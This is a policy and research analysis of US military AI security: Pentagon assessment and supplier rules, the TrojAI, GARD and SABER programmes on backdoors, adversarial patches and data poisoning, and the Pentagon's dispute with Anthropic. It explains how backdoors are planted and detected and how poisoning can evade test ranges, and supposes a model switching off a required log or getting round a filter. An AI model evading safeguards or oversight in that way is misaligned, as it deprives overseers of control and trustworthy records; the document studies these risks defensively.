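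Basumallik and colleagues similarly object that some of the most powerful systems, in very consequential settings, may be available to only a few people. They also find it unclear how far the framework applies to systems that aren't major, since the team has to write it for all the models in use but the Pentagon has to apply it only to major systems. The expected number of people at risk would be a better threshold than the number of users, though harder for officials to estimate. The simplest fix would be to keep the 500-user threshold and also include any system whose errors could get someone killed.

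### Overlaps and gaps

The table shows how often the three sections return to the same subjects.

| Subject | AI cybersecurity policy (1512) | Supplier rules (1513) | Assessment framework (1533) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Standards for testing and auditing | Protection for testing software | Testing procedures |
| Monitoring | Standards for monitoring | Continuous monitoring and incident reports | Periods for validating models |
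| Governance | Governance associated with cybersecurity | Governance of security measures | Governance of development, testing and use |
| Suppliers | Supply chain attacks | Counterfeit parts and poisoned data | Records of how developers built the model |
| Staff | Training on AI vulnerabilities | Training and insider threats | No requirement |

Even specialists can confuse sections 1512 and 1513. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), an overview for members of Congress, describes the policy in section 1512 as covering counterfeit parts and data poisoning and as extending existing cybersecurity frameworks, but those details are in section 1513. The error is small, but a supplier who relied on the overview could look for the rules on poisoned data in the wrong section.

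Some overlap is useful. If the security staff and the assessment team both have to think about testing, one of them is more likely to test the drone on a painted vehicle. But overlap also leads to repeated work. The drone's supplier might have to test its prompt injection filter under the security policy, report on the same filter under the supplier rules, and test it again for the assessment team. Congress told the team to find ways to reuse assessments by other government agencies, but gave no such instruction about tests that the Pentagon's own security staff had already done.

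The order of the deadlines could add to the waste, because the security policy was due almost a year before the assessment framework. Suppose the developers retrain the drone in 2026 to satisfy the policy, then retrain it in 2027 because the assessment team finds that it does worse in fog. The security staff would have to start over. A shared schedule would avoid this, and nothing in the act prevents the Pentagon from making one.

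Fog is mainly the assessment team's responsibility, under performance and testing. If the drone isn't major, no one has to apply the framework to it by any particular date. The act would otherwise require a fog test only if "corruption" in the security policy were read broadly enough to include fog.

An enemy vehicle painted to mislead a model is again the hardest case to assign. Section 1512 doesn't list it as a threat. Section 1513 covers "adversarial tampering with artificial intelligence systems", but here the enemy has tampered with its own vehicle, not the AI system. Section 1533 requires testing but doesn't mention an adversary. All three sections are worded loosely enough for an official to include paint, but none of the three officials would break the law by leaving it to the others. Adding one line to the security policy about inputs that an enemy has altered to mislead a model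 would be enough to assign responsibility for it.

### After the deadlines

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Pentagon met its deadlines in 2026, because Congress asked for reports and briefings to its own committees and did not tell the Pentagon to publish them. The Pentagon does not seem to have published the AI cybersecurity policy, but it may have issued one internally. In early August, the opinion piece *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* in the *Washington Examiner* described the report on AI security as three weeks away. It is not publicly clear whether the committees received the report by 31 August.

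The same goes for the assessment team. Basumallik and colleagues wrote in July, a month after the team was due, but describe only what the act requires of it. They looked for signs of another body in the act, a committee on advanced AI that the Pentagon had to set up by 1 April, and by 30 June had found no public evidence that it existed. They did not think this was necessarily a cause for concern, because the Pentagon had no duty to announce the committee. That reasoning is fair and also applies to the team. Still, CDAO has to lead the team and was already short of staff, so a slow start wouldn't be surprising.

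The defence secretary must brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each of the four steps in section 1533, beginning with the creation of the team. Because the deadline runs from completion, a missed step doesn't by itself trigger a briefing, and members would have to notice it and ask.

The supplier rules should be easier to track, because contractors must see them in order to obey them. There is also better evidence of trouble with these rules, from the scheme that Congress told the Pentagon to build on.

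### The pause in contractor certification

That scheme is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which sets levels of cybersecurity for companies that handle certain kinds of sensitive but unclassified defence information. Under section 1513, the AI rules should extend existing schemes such as CMMC as far as feasible. Crowell & Moring note that CMMC began with the defence act for fiscal year 2020 and that the Pentagon finalised it only in autumn 2025.

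In the first phase, which is still in force, the Pentagon can require contractors to assess themselves. The second phase would have required many contractors to be assessed by independent companies from 10 November 2026 (Alspach, 2026, *CMMC*), but the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July. The self-assessments would continue without the planned certificates, Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review*.

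The Pentagon suspended the second phase mainly because it expected the requirements to drive companies out of defence work when the forces urgently needed their products. Compliance was especially expensive for small businesses, with an estimated cost of more than $7 billion, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). Officials said they wanted to cut red tape without reducing security, and they continued to enforce an existing NIST standard for protecting such information.

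In the Orange Book's terms, the Pentagon kept the security features and gave up some of the assurance. The drone's supplier must still control who can reach its servers, but the army now usually relies on the supplier's own statement that it does so, instead of an independent assessor's. The independent assessors raised this with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, who accepted that the department still had to work out how to prove that contractors were following the rules, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. The Pentagon can send its own assessors, but only to selected companies.

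A better argument than cost was Davies's point that "compliance doesn't equal security," because a certificate describes a company on one day and attackers keep changing their methods. She also objected that the scheme protected data and ignored factory machinery. Her first point is right, but it is an argument for checking more often. A supplier's self-assessment also describes only one day, and whoever does it has an interest in the result.

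The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, totalling over 10,000 pages, and Davies said that people rather than AI were reading them. More than half of the respondents favoured the pause and some reform. The responses are useful evidence about the burden on contractors but weaker evidence about security, since contractors would have had to pay for the assessments.

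A task force had 60 days to review the whole scheme. By late October it had outlined several short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The AI rules don't legally have to wait for those changes. Congress required the Pentagon to build on existing schemes only where feasible, and the Pentagon could use NIST's standards in the meantime. In practice, officials may be reluctant to add AI requirements to a scheme they are trying to make lighter.

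### The case for speed

Three weeks after the act became law, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed a memo that gave the department quite different priorities. His stated aim in the memo, the AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), dated 9 January, was to accelerate American dominance in military AI. Kraus quotes its judgement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means that an AI system pursues the goals its makers or users intend. Hegseth wanted officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and he created a Barrier Removal Board to deal with whatever slows AI down.

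The serious argument behind this is that delaying a drone for further tests can endanger more patrols than its errors would. Suppose that over the next six months an army will send out 500 patrols, and 20 of them will have an armoured column ahead. Scouts find the column in time in half of these cases, so ten patrols drive into one. A hurriedly tested drone that misses 10% of columns would leave only two patrols in danger. If the army spends the six months on further tests instead of using the drone, it avoids some embarrassment over the drone's errors, but eight more patrols drive into a column.

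The argument depends on two assumptions. One is that the enemy doesn't adapt. If the army replaces its scouts with the drone, and the enemy has paint that defeats the drone 90% of the time, 18 patrols are surprised instead of ten. If h is the share of columns with hostile paint, the drone and the scouts do equally well when

10% × (1 − h) + 90% × h = 50%, which gives h = 50%

So the untested drone is the better choice as long as fewer than half the columns carry the paint, which may well be true in the first month. But the enemy controls h and has good reason to increase it once the paint works.

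The other assumption is that the drone replaces the scouts. If the army kept both, and paint didn't fool the scouts, nine patrols would be surprised even if every column were painted (20 × 90% × 50%), which is slightly fewer than with no drone. Moving fast is therefore much easier to defend when people keep their older precautions until they have the evidence, but it often means dropping them.

In section 1513, Congress told the secretary to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefits of reducing security risks, and to do so transparently. Basumallik and colleagues think the section gives at least as much weight to security as to delay, and they contrast it with a memo from which they quote the phrase "speed wins". The disagreement is mostly about when to make the comparison. Congress wanted officials to make it as they wrote the rules, when they could see both the drawbacks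 and the benefits, whereas Hegseth decided in advance, for the whole department, in favour of speed. His general rule saves time and will be right for some systems, probably including many office tools, but it is a poor guide for the few systems that an enemy can cause to fail in ways it chooses.

Kraus thinks the Pentagon and Congress agree on security, because Hegseth's account of responsible AI includes capabilities "employed securely". He expects more disagreement over the assessment framework, which might focus less on safety than the text of the act suggests. This is plausible, though the pause in July shows that speed can take priority over security checks too.

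Hegseth's waiver team has no power over statutes, so the Pentagon still has to produce the framework and assess its major systems. But Congress left the content of the framework to the Pentagon. A requirement to test drones against painted vehicles, for example, would be the department's own rule. The department could waive that rule, or never write it, and still give Congress its briefing.

In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement processes so that they could adopt the most advanced models rapidly. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell how this would fit with the assessment team's guidelines, which aren't due until 2027. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, the memorandum's themes, which include assurance and accountability, are likely to become contract requirements. The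 drone's supplier could then have a contract that requires "assurance" before the team has decided what the Pentagon should assess.

### The next defence act

In December 2026, Congress was still working on the act for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. The House published a version the same day, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

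The House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) again puts testing and security in separate provisions. One would change a faster route for testing that Congress created in the 2026 act. Another would set up a trial of software that automatically manages data security for AI systems. Such software looks for sensitive data that too many people can access. It might find the drone's training pictures on an open server, but it would not detect poisoned pictures among them.

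Critics wanted the act to do more. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (Center for American Progress, 2026) called for it to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. A separate Senate bill from October would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

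The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* summarises relevant proposals that a House subcommittee put forward in May, which negotiators were free to change or drop. Two of them have the same section numbers as parts of the 2026 act. The proposed section 1512 would have CDAO create a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, with security and governance as parts of the same process. This could reduce duplicated work, but it could also lead people to rush both kinds of check.

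The new section 1513 would make the Pentagon update its policy on autonomous weapons and on AI that supports or influences decisions about using force. The updated policy would have to set requirements for testing, human involvement and rapid revalidation, meaning a quick check that a system still works after a change. The policy would probably cover the drone's labelling software even when a pilot flies the drone. Coverage would not depend on the software having 500 users.

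A third proposal, section 1501, would create one programme for reporting and fixing both AI "incidents" and AI "vulnerabilities", from development through to use in the field. If its definitions were broad enough, an operator who found that the drone had mistaken an armoured vehicle for a lorry could report the error at once and leave investigators to determine whether fog or paint caused it.

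## Research programmes on deceived and tampered models

Investigators need methods to distinguish deceptive paint from fog, and a model with a backdoor from a clean one. Three American research programmes study these attacks. TrojAI looked for backdoors in finished models, GARD developed defences against deceptive inputs, and SABER tests whether attacks that succeed in a laboratory also succeed in the field.

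### An early division of the work

In 2020, Shipp and colleagues divided research on such attacks into three topics. "AI Trusted Robustness" is the overlap between trustworthy AI and resistance to attack, for instance whether a drone that reliably labels vehicles still does so after an enemy has painted them. "AI System Security" covers everything around the model, from the collection of training pictures to the computer on board. "AI/ML Architecture Vulnerabilities" covers the different attacks that different kinds of learning allow. For example, software that monitors the drone for unusual behaviour may learn from live data what is normal. An attacker who changes those data gradually can shift the baseline without setting off an alarm.

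This division works better for sorting research questions than for sorting attacks. Shipp and colleagues mention TrojAI under trusted robustness but discuss data poisoning, the most common way to plant a backdoor, under system security. Their agenda was more useful for identifying gaps. Most defensive research dealt only with the model and not with the stages before and after it, and researchers had done too little work on evaluating a model's security. TrojAI and GARD concentrated on models. The later SABER programme covers the whole system, and Nathaniel Bastian, its manager in 2025, co-wrote the 2020 agenda.

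### TrojAI's hidden models

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. The programme investigated whether software could examine a finished model and detect a planted backdoor. IARPA chose finished models because many organisations get theirs from outside and never see the training data, as an army might with the model in its drone. According to IARPA's *TrojAI* (2024), the programme "seeks to defend AI systems" by detecting attacks before deployment, so the test it produced was meant as a form of protection.

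According to the final report, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues' *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a test team that included NIST trained 19,264 models over a series of rounds and planted backdoors in about half of them. The models ranged from networks with only a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion weights. The team published some of the models, identifying those with backdoors, and kept the rest secret. Contractors and any outsiders who wanted to take part then submitted detection software, which NIST tested on the secret models.

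NIST ran each detector on a virtual machine with no network connection, so that the software could not send information about the secret models back to its developers. Without this precaution, NIST could not have trusted the test results.

The test team also tried to exclude badly trained models, because a model that often confuses lorries with cars can look as if someone has tampered with it. This made the contest a clearer test of detection. But an army may well have to examine a mediocre model, so it should expect more false alarms than there were in the contest.

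### Two ways to look for a backdoor

Weight analysis, one of the two main methods, examines a model's weights without running it. Software calculates summary figures for each layer, such as the average weight and how widely the weights vary, and passes them to a classifier that researchers trained on clean and tampered models.

A backdoor can leave traces in the weights because the model has to learn an extra task. If a certain mark makes the drone label any vehicle as a car, the part of the model that produces the label "car" must respond to marked lorries and armoured vehicles as well as to cars. One TrojAI team found that the final-layer weights for the label a backdoor targets tend to have an unusually large sum.

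This method is fast and needs no pictures, but it usually needs many example models already known to be clean or backdoored. It also tends to work less well on larger models, because an attacker can spread the changes thinly over more weights. If the drone's supplier started from a public model, an examiner can subtract the public model's weights and look only at what the supplier changed. That makes detection easier, unless the public model already had the backdoor.

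The other method, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger. The software adds a patch to pictures of armoured vehicles and adjusts the patch's colours and shape, step by step, to make the model more likely to answer "car". If it finds a small patch that makes the model answer "car" for nearly every vehicle, the model may well have a backdoor. An engineer can then check the result by putting the patch on a real vehicle, whereas weight analysis produces only a score.

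Trigger inversion takes much more computing. In August 2022, contractors had ten minutes to examine each object detection model, but several existing programs needed an average of 50 hours. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut this to a few hundred seconds, mainly by focusing on the labels and parts of the picture that seemed most promising.

Clean models complicate both methods because ordinary training can leave weaknesses that act like backdoors, which Reese and colleagues call "natural Trojans". On some clean models, the software can find a patch that works more than half the time. Whether a weakness arose by accident matters a great deal to an investigator deciding whether to accuse the supplier, but not to an operator who needs a correct label, since an enemy could use it either way.

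### Accuracy by type of model

The programme's main measure was the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen tampered model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows teams' results in five of the rounds.

| Type of model | Date of round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
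|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, two model designs | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Recognising street signs | September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, more varied models and data | February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Moving through a simple simulated world | July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spotting malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The object detection rounds are the most relevant to the drone, which also has to find and label vehicles in a picture. In the first of these rounds, the models had only two designs and the data came from a single source, and both methods worked well. Weight analysis did much worse when the test team varied the designs and data. A second version of it scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. Trigger inversion would therefore be the safer choice for a drone with an unfamiliar design.

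Language models had the best detection scores, with four teams achieving an AUC of 1.00 in the April 2024 round, but the test set contained only 12 models. If six had backdoors, a detector that catches just 61% of backdoors would still have about a 5% chance of catching all six (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, which they describe as an unsolved problem, and their caution is better supported than the perfect scores. There are far too many possible texts to search, and a trigger can be a topic or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

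### Unfamiliar backdoors

Detectors often did worse on models unlike those their developers had prepared for. The test team ran detectors from each of three image recognition rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on the models from the other two. Several that had done well in their own round did poorly in the others, though one group's later entries did better on earlier models. Moving from images to language required substantial new work even when the basic method stayed the same.

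Less reliable backdoors could also be harder to find. In the April 2024 round, every trigger in a tampered model had to work more than 95% of the time. In July 2024 the test team tried the four detectors with perfect scores on models whose triggers worked less often. Results varied, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. Detectors held up better in a similar experiment on question-answering models, where the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05 even though most of the backdoors worked less than half the time.

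An enemy might accept a less reliable backdoor. A mark that hides only 60% of its armoured vehicles from a drone would still be very useful, and the drone's mistakes would look more like ordinary errors. So when a supplier reports that a scan found nothing, the buyer also needs to know which kinds of backdoor the developers tested the scanner on.

### What a warning would mean

Even a good detector gives many false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose an agency screens 10,000 models, 1% of which have a backdoor, with a detector that flags 90% of the tampered models and 10% of the clean ones. These rates are not TrojAI results, but they are compatible with an AUC of 0.9.

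| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is

90 / 1,080 ≈ 8.3%, or about 1 in 12

If one drone model in a hundred had a backdoor and the army rejected every model the detector flagged, 11 out of 12 rejections would be mistakes. In the TrojAI contest, where about half the models had backdoors, about 90% of the same detector's warnings would have been correct. The agency would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.9% for half the warnings to be correct at the one-in-a-hundred rate.

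The screening would still be worthwhile, because only 10 of the 8,920 models it doesn't flag have a backdoor, or about 0.1%, compared with 1% before screening. The 3,000 ordinary trials of the drone would hardly have changed the odds, because they had only about a 0.3% chance of including the trigger.

The agency should therefore treat a warning as a reason to look more closely. It could run a second detector of the other type. If the second had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, a model that both flagged would have a backdoor with probability

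(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.99) = 45%

The two detectors' mistakes probably aren't fully independent, because a natural weakness might set off both. Requiring warnings from both would also raise the share of tampered models missed from 10% to 19%. A physical test of the suspected trigger would be better evidence, though it might still not show whether anyone planted the trigger.

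The one-in-a-hundred figure is the hardest part to justify. Nobody knows how many of the models on sale have backdoors, and an enemy is more likely to target a military supplier than a maker of photo software. An examiner should repeat the calculation with several starting figures before deciding how much to trust a warning.

### Removing a backdoor

If the agency finds a backdoor, it may prefer to repair the model, since a new one could be expensive. IARPA added repair to the programme in 2022, and the test team measured it with a score called fidelity:

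Fidelity = (share of the backdoor's success removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

Suppose the trigger worked on 90% of marked vehicles before the repair and 9% afterwards, while the drone's accuracy on ordinary vehicles fell from 95% to 90%. The repair cut the backdoor's success rate by nine-tenths and kept about 95% of the drone's original accuracy, so the repair's fidelity is 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.85.

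A team from the research company SRI achieved a fidelity above 0.9 on image recognition models by correcting the model's internal signals as each picture came in. For language models, the best score on a leaderboard from late 2024 was only 0.52. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved scientific problem, because no one can be sure that a repaired model is clean. An agency that can replace the drone's model with one from a better-documented source would usually be wiser to do so.

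### GARD and defences against deceptive inputs

An enemy can use paint to fool a model that nobody has tampered with, and searching for planted backdoors would not solve that problem. In February 2019, the same month that IARPA announced TrojAI, DARPA (2019) introduced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to develop "a new generation of defenses" against deceptive inputs. Earlier defences worked only against particular attacks that their designers had chosen in advance. GARD's aim was to find out whether researchers could build defences against broad categories of attack, and whether a theory could explain why models are so easy to deceive.

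The programme also set out to improve testing. On its *GARD* web page, DARPA objected that simple measures of robustness may have little to do with security. Research teams therefore tested their defences on Armory, a platform that the Pentagon's AI office later listed among its own tools. According to ExecutiveGov (2021), MITRE created the datasets and scenarios, and the attacks came from a shared software library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. So for the most part the attacker was a program, and the researchers judged a defence by how well the model performed under attack in a common scenario.

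GARD also published a dataset of real-world patches designed to fool object detection models. A drone developer could use it to check whether a defence that works on digitally altered pictures also works on a printed patch, which may appear at an angle or in poor light.

DARPA (2021) described Armory as a way to test defences against "known attacks", which was an important limitation, although researchers could also change the scenarios. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on language models later showed how misleading such tests can be. GARD's researchers were aware of the danger of weak tests, and Google contributed "test dummies", defences based on common ideas, to train people who evaluate defences.

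It is difficult to tell how well GARD's own defences worked. DARPA's web page lists the tools but gives no success rates. In March 2024, as the programme was ending, the DARPA official Matt Turek called its defences "state-of-the-art", according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). That term compares them with other defences, which may also be weak, so an army could not use it to estimate how often a painted armoured vehicle would still fool its drone.

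GARD began as a programme for protecting models, but it probably contributed more to testing them. The two purposes were closely related from the start. *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in January 2022, introduced the programme's tools by arguing that the military could trust AI only if someone defended it.

### SABER and attacks in the field

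Most researchers who fool a model can read its weights and control exactly what input it receives, which an enemy may be unable to do. The web page for DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), announced in March 2025, therefore describes the security risks of battlefield AI in operation as "largely unknown". Despite its name, SABER funds tools to attack military systems that contain AI, rather than defences, in order to find out how serious the risks are.

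DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), sets out a 24-month programme with two field exercises. In one, attackers try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the other, they try to stop drones from completing missions such as reconnaissance. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four week-long experiments. The first experiment provides a baseline using existing methods, and the other three use new tools.

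Contractors develop the tools, and other research teams provide the vehicles and drones. A government team then attacks the systems and measures the results. This arrangement is efficient, but the government team has an interest in the success of the attacks it judges, so an independent analyst should check the measurements.

The attackers start without passwords, model weights or any hidden way in. During the exercise, they may steal the weights and use them to design a better patch. They may also break into a store of training data and poison the next version of the model. In one of DARPA's examples, poisoning makes a model perform worse in a particular environment but still do well on test ranges. The army's accuracy trials would not detect this kind of attack, however many vehicles the evaluators used.

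According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the attackers will get different amounts of information about the systems, so that the agency can see how much the information helps them. The attackers will also have to consider several sensors at once. Paint that fools an ordinary camera may not fool a thermal one, so the tests could show whether adding a thermal camera would make a drone harder to deceive.

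The rules exclude attacks on the parts of a system that come after the AI. Forging the drone's radio messages, for example, would not count, though it would endanger a patrol just as much. This keeps the exercises focused on weaknesses specific to AI. A good result in SABER would therefore not show that the whole drone is secure, and ordinary cybersecurity testers would still have to examine the radio link.

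DARPA measures the attackers with a formula:

Effectiveness = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1, and the weights a, b and c reflect how much each matters in the exercise. A higher score is better for the attackers.

Suppose the weights are all one third. In the first experiment, the attackers halve the drones' success rate, so P is 0.5, and T and C are also 0.5. The score is 1/0.5 = 2. Later the attackers do no more damage but need only half the time and money, so T and C fall to 0.25. The score becomes

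1 / ((0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 3) = 3

This is an increase of 50%, even though the drones complete as many missions as before. DARPA's targets are increases of 10%, 20% and 40% over the baseline by the third, sixth and ninth months. The attackers could therefore meet every target without making the drones fail more often. Cheaper attacks matter because more enemies can afford them, but a commander deciding whether to use the drone needs to see P separately, with a description of the attack.

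DARPA published these targets before the exercises began, so they are not evidence of how vulnerable any system is. The call for proposals treats laboratory results as an upper limit on what attacks can achieve in practice. That is reasonable for a single method such as a printed patch, which bad weather or an awkward angle can spoil. It is less convincing for combined attacks, because using a stolen model and paint together could achieve more than either did in a laboratory. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian said that researchers had not fully explored how an enemy might combine different attacks.

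### From research to military testing

GARD has the clearest link to military testing. By March 2024 DARPA had given the Pentagon's AI office some of the programme's tools and capabilities. Turek expected the office to customise them and make them available across the department. Testers therefore have software that can attack a drone's model, but this doesn't show that they have used it on any particular weapon or that the drones in service contain GARD's defences.

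TrojAI's results have spread mainly through research. Its datasets are public, and NIST ran an open leaderboard. Reese and colleagues' chapter on the programme's commercial and governmental impact describes the dangers and the need for standard tests, but names no military test office that uses the detectors. The chapter recommends that organisations have an AI red team or a certification body examine models for critical systems before deployment. It also recommends checks on where data and models came from, filters on inputs and continuous monitoring, because no single safeguard is enough.

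SABER works with military systems from the start and focuses on ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years. But its exercises are research and do not determine whether the forces accept a system. The government team is to record its methods and lessons for other testers, so that such attacks can become a routine part of operational testing. The Pentagon's operational test office, already short of staff, would then need enough skilled people to carry out the attacks.

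## When the supplier or the model is the suspected threat

Most British and American rules for defence AI assume that the system can be trusted and protect it from outsiders. The attackers in DARPA's SABER exercises likewise start outside the drone, without passwords or model weights. But the company that made the language model in the drone's ground station has had the weights from the beginning, and the model itself may be able to read the army's messages and run programs. Trust is harder to assume with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which only a few companies make and which can carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions.

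### A bill on insider threats

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent reports that it would give the defence secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions. These companies would have to describe their security measures and identify who has access to their models' weights and training. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that the information was still accurate and complete.

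A company would also have 72 hours from discovery to report a national security incident, such as theft of model weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour in a model. The seven days would start when the company discovers that the issue is material. Suppose a supplier finds on 1 March that a thief has copied its weights and that its model has switched off a log it was supposed to keep. The report on the theft is due by 4 March. If the company takes until 20 March to conclude that the log issue is material, its report on the model isn't due until 27 March. Companies would have a reason to delay such conclusions, so the Pentagon's rules should limit how long they can take.

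The bill would require companies to share information about unauthorised access, theft and sabotage. They would also have to share past evasions of safeguards, unprompted autonomous actions and other "concerning" behaviour by the models, none of which requires an attacker. A language model that gets round a filter to finish the daily report is failing to do what its users intended. That would normally be a matter for AI assurance, but under the bill the failure would go into a security report.

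An insider threat is normally a person who misuses legitimate access, and Banks has explained the bill in those terms. According to Fox, he was particularly concerned about Chinese nationals working in American AI laboratories. A House amendment from June, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), also groups insider threats with espionage and "other personnel-related security risks". A model's conduct is treated as an insider threat only because the senators put it in the same reports. Gillibrand's own earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), set a precedent. According to Small Wars Journal, it would have required contractors to report deceptive behaviour by a model, as well as stolen weights and poisoned training data.

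The comparison with an employee is useful in one way, because a misbehaving model, like a dishonest clerk, doesn't have to break into the ground station, so a stronger outer defence won't stop it. But the contract threshold fits this risk poorly. The drone's maker might have a $5 million contract and not have to report anything, even if its software had the same access as a frontier model. The Pentagon would also have to decide how to count contracts like the four it signed with frontier AI companies in 2025, each worth "up to" $200 million.

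According to Mondaq, the House subcommittee's proposed programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities would treat as a vulnerability any exploitable weakness or systemic issue that could affect a mission, create safety risks or lead to unauthorised behaviour. The disabled log would therefore count whether or not anyone or anything was a threat.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

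By the time of the Senate bill, the Pentagon had already treated one of its AI suppliers, Anthropic, as a security risk. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won an agreement with CDAO worth up to $200 million. Its terms of use for the Pentagon forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

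In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply its models without restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February.

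The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The government later conceded that no statute supported this ban on contractors. Formal determinations followed on 3 March. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026) reported that the designation had previously gone only to companies from adversary nations, such as China's Huawei.

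### What "supply chain risk" means in law

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* notes that the Pentagon acted under two statutes, whose definitions are similar but not identical. Anthropic had to challenge the Pentagon's actions under each statute in a different court.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
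| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, extraction of data, or other manipulation |
| What they might do it to | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Decision | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: exclusion lawful |

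Under either statute, the official must find that the action is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. A contractor who planted a backdoor in the drone's model would clearly meet both definitions. It is much less clear that a supplier meets either one by barring the army, in its contract, from using the model to choose targets.

### The arguments and the rulings

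Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the Pentagon's case in a memo on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain backdoors. He also argued that Anthropic's terms gave the company a veto over operations. In a later statement to the court, he said Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if the Pentagon called to ask for them in real time.

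Anthropic replied that it could not do what Michael feared. It hands over a finished model and afterwards cannot view the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or switch it off. A new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The government did not rebut this evidence, and by the summer it had narrowed its argument to the risk that Anthropic would poison a future version.

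In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that Congress had aimed section 3252 at covert acts, not at a supplier's open position on contract terms. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its only remaining concern was that it did not trust the company. She doubted that this concern was genuine, because Michael wrote to Anthropic on 4 March, a day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it.

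Her ruling also exposed a weakness in how the Pentagon gathered its evidence. Its regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote this assessment while he was negotiating the contract. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation. Even if that is so, Powell and Oswald had good reason to want different people to supply and judge the evidence on an AI system. The Pentagon's records also contained no discussion of its own tests of Claude and no explanation of why those tests would miss a hidden fault.

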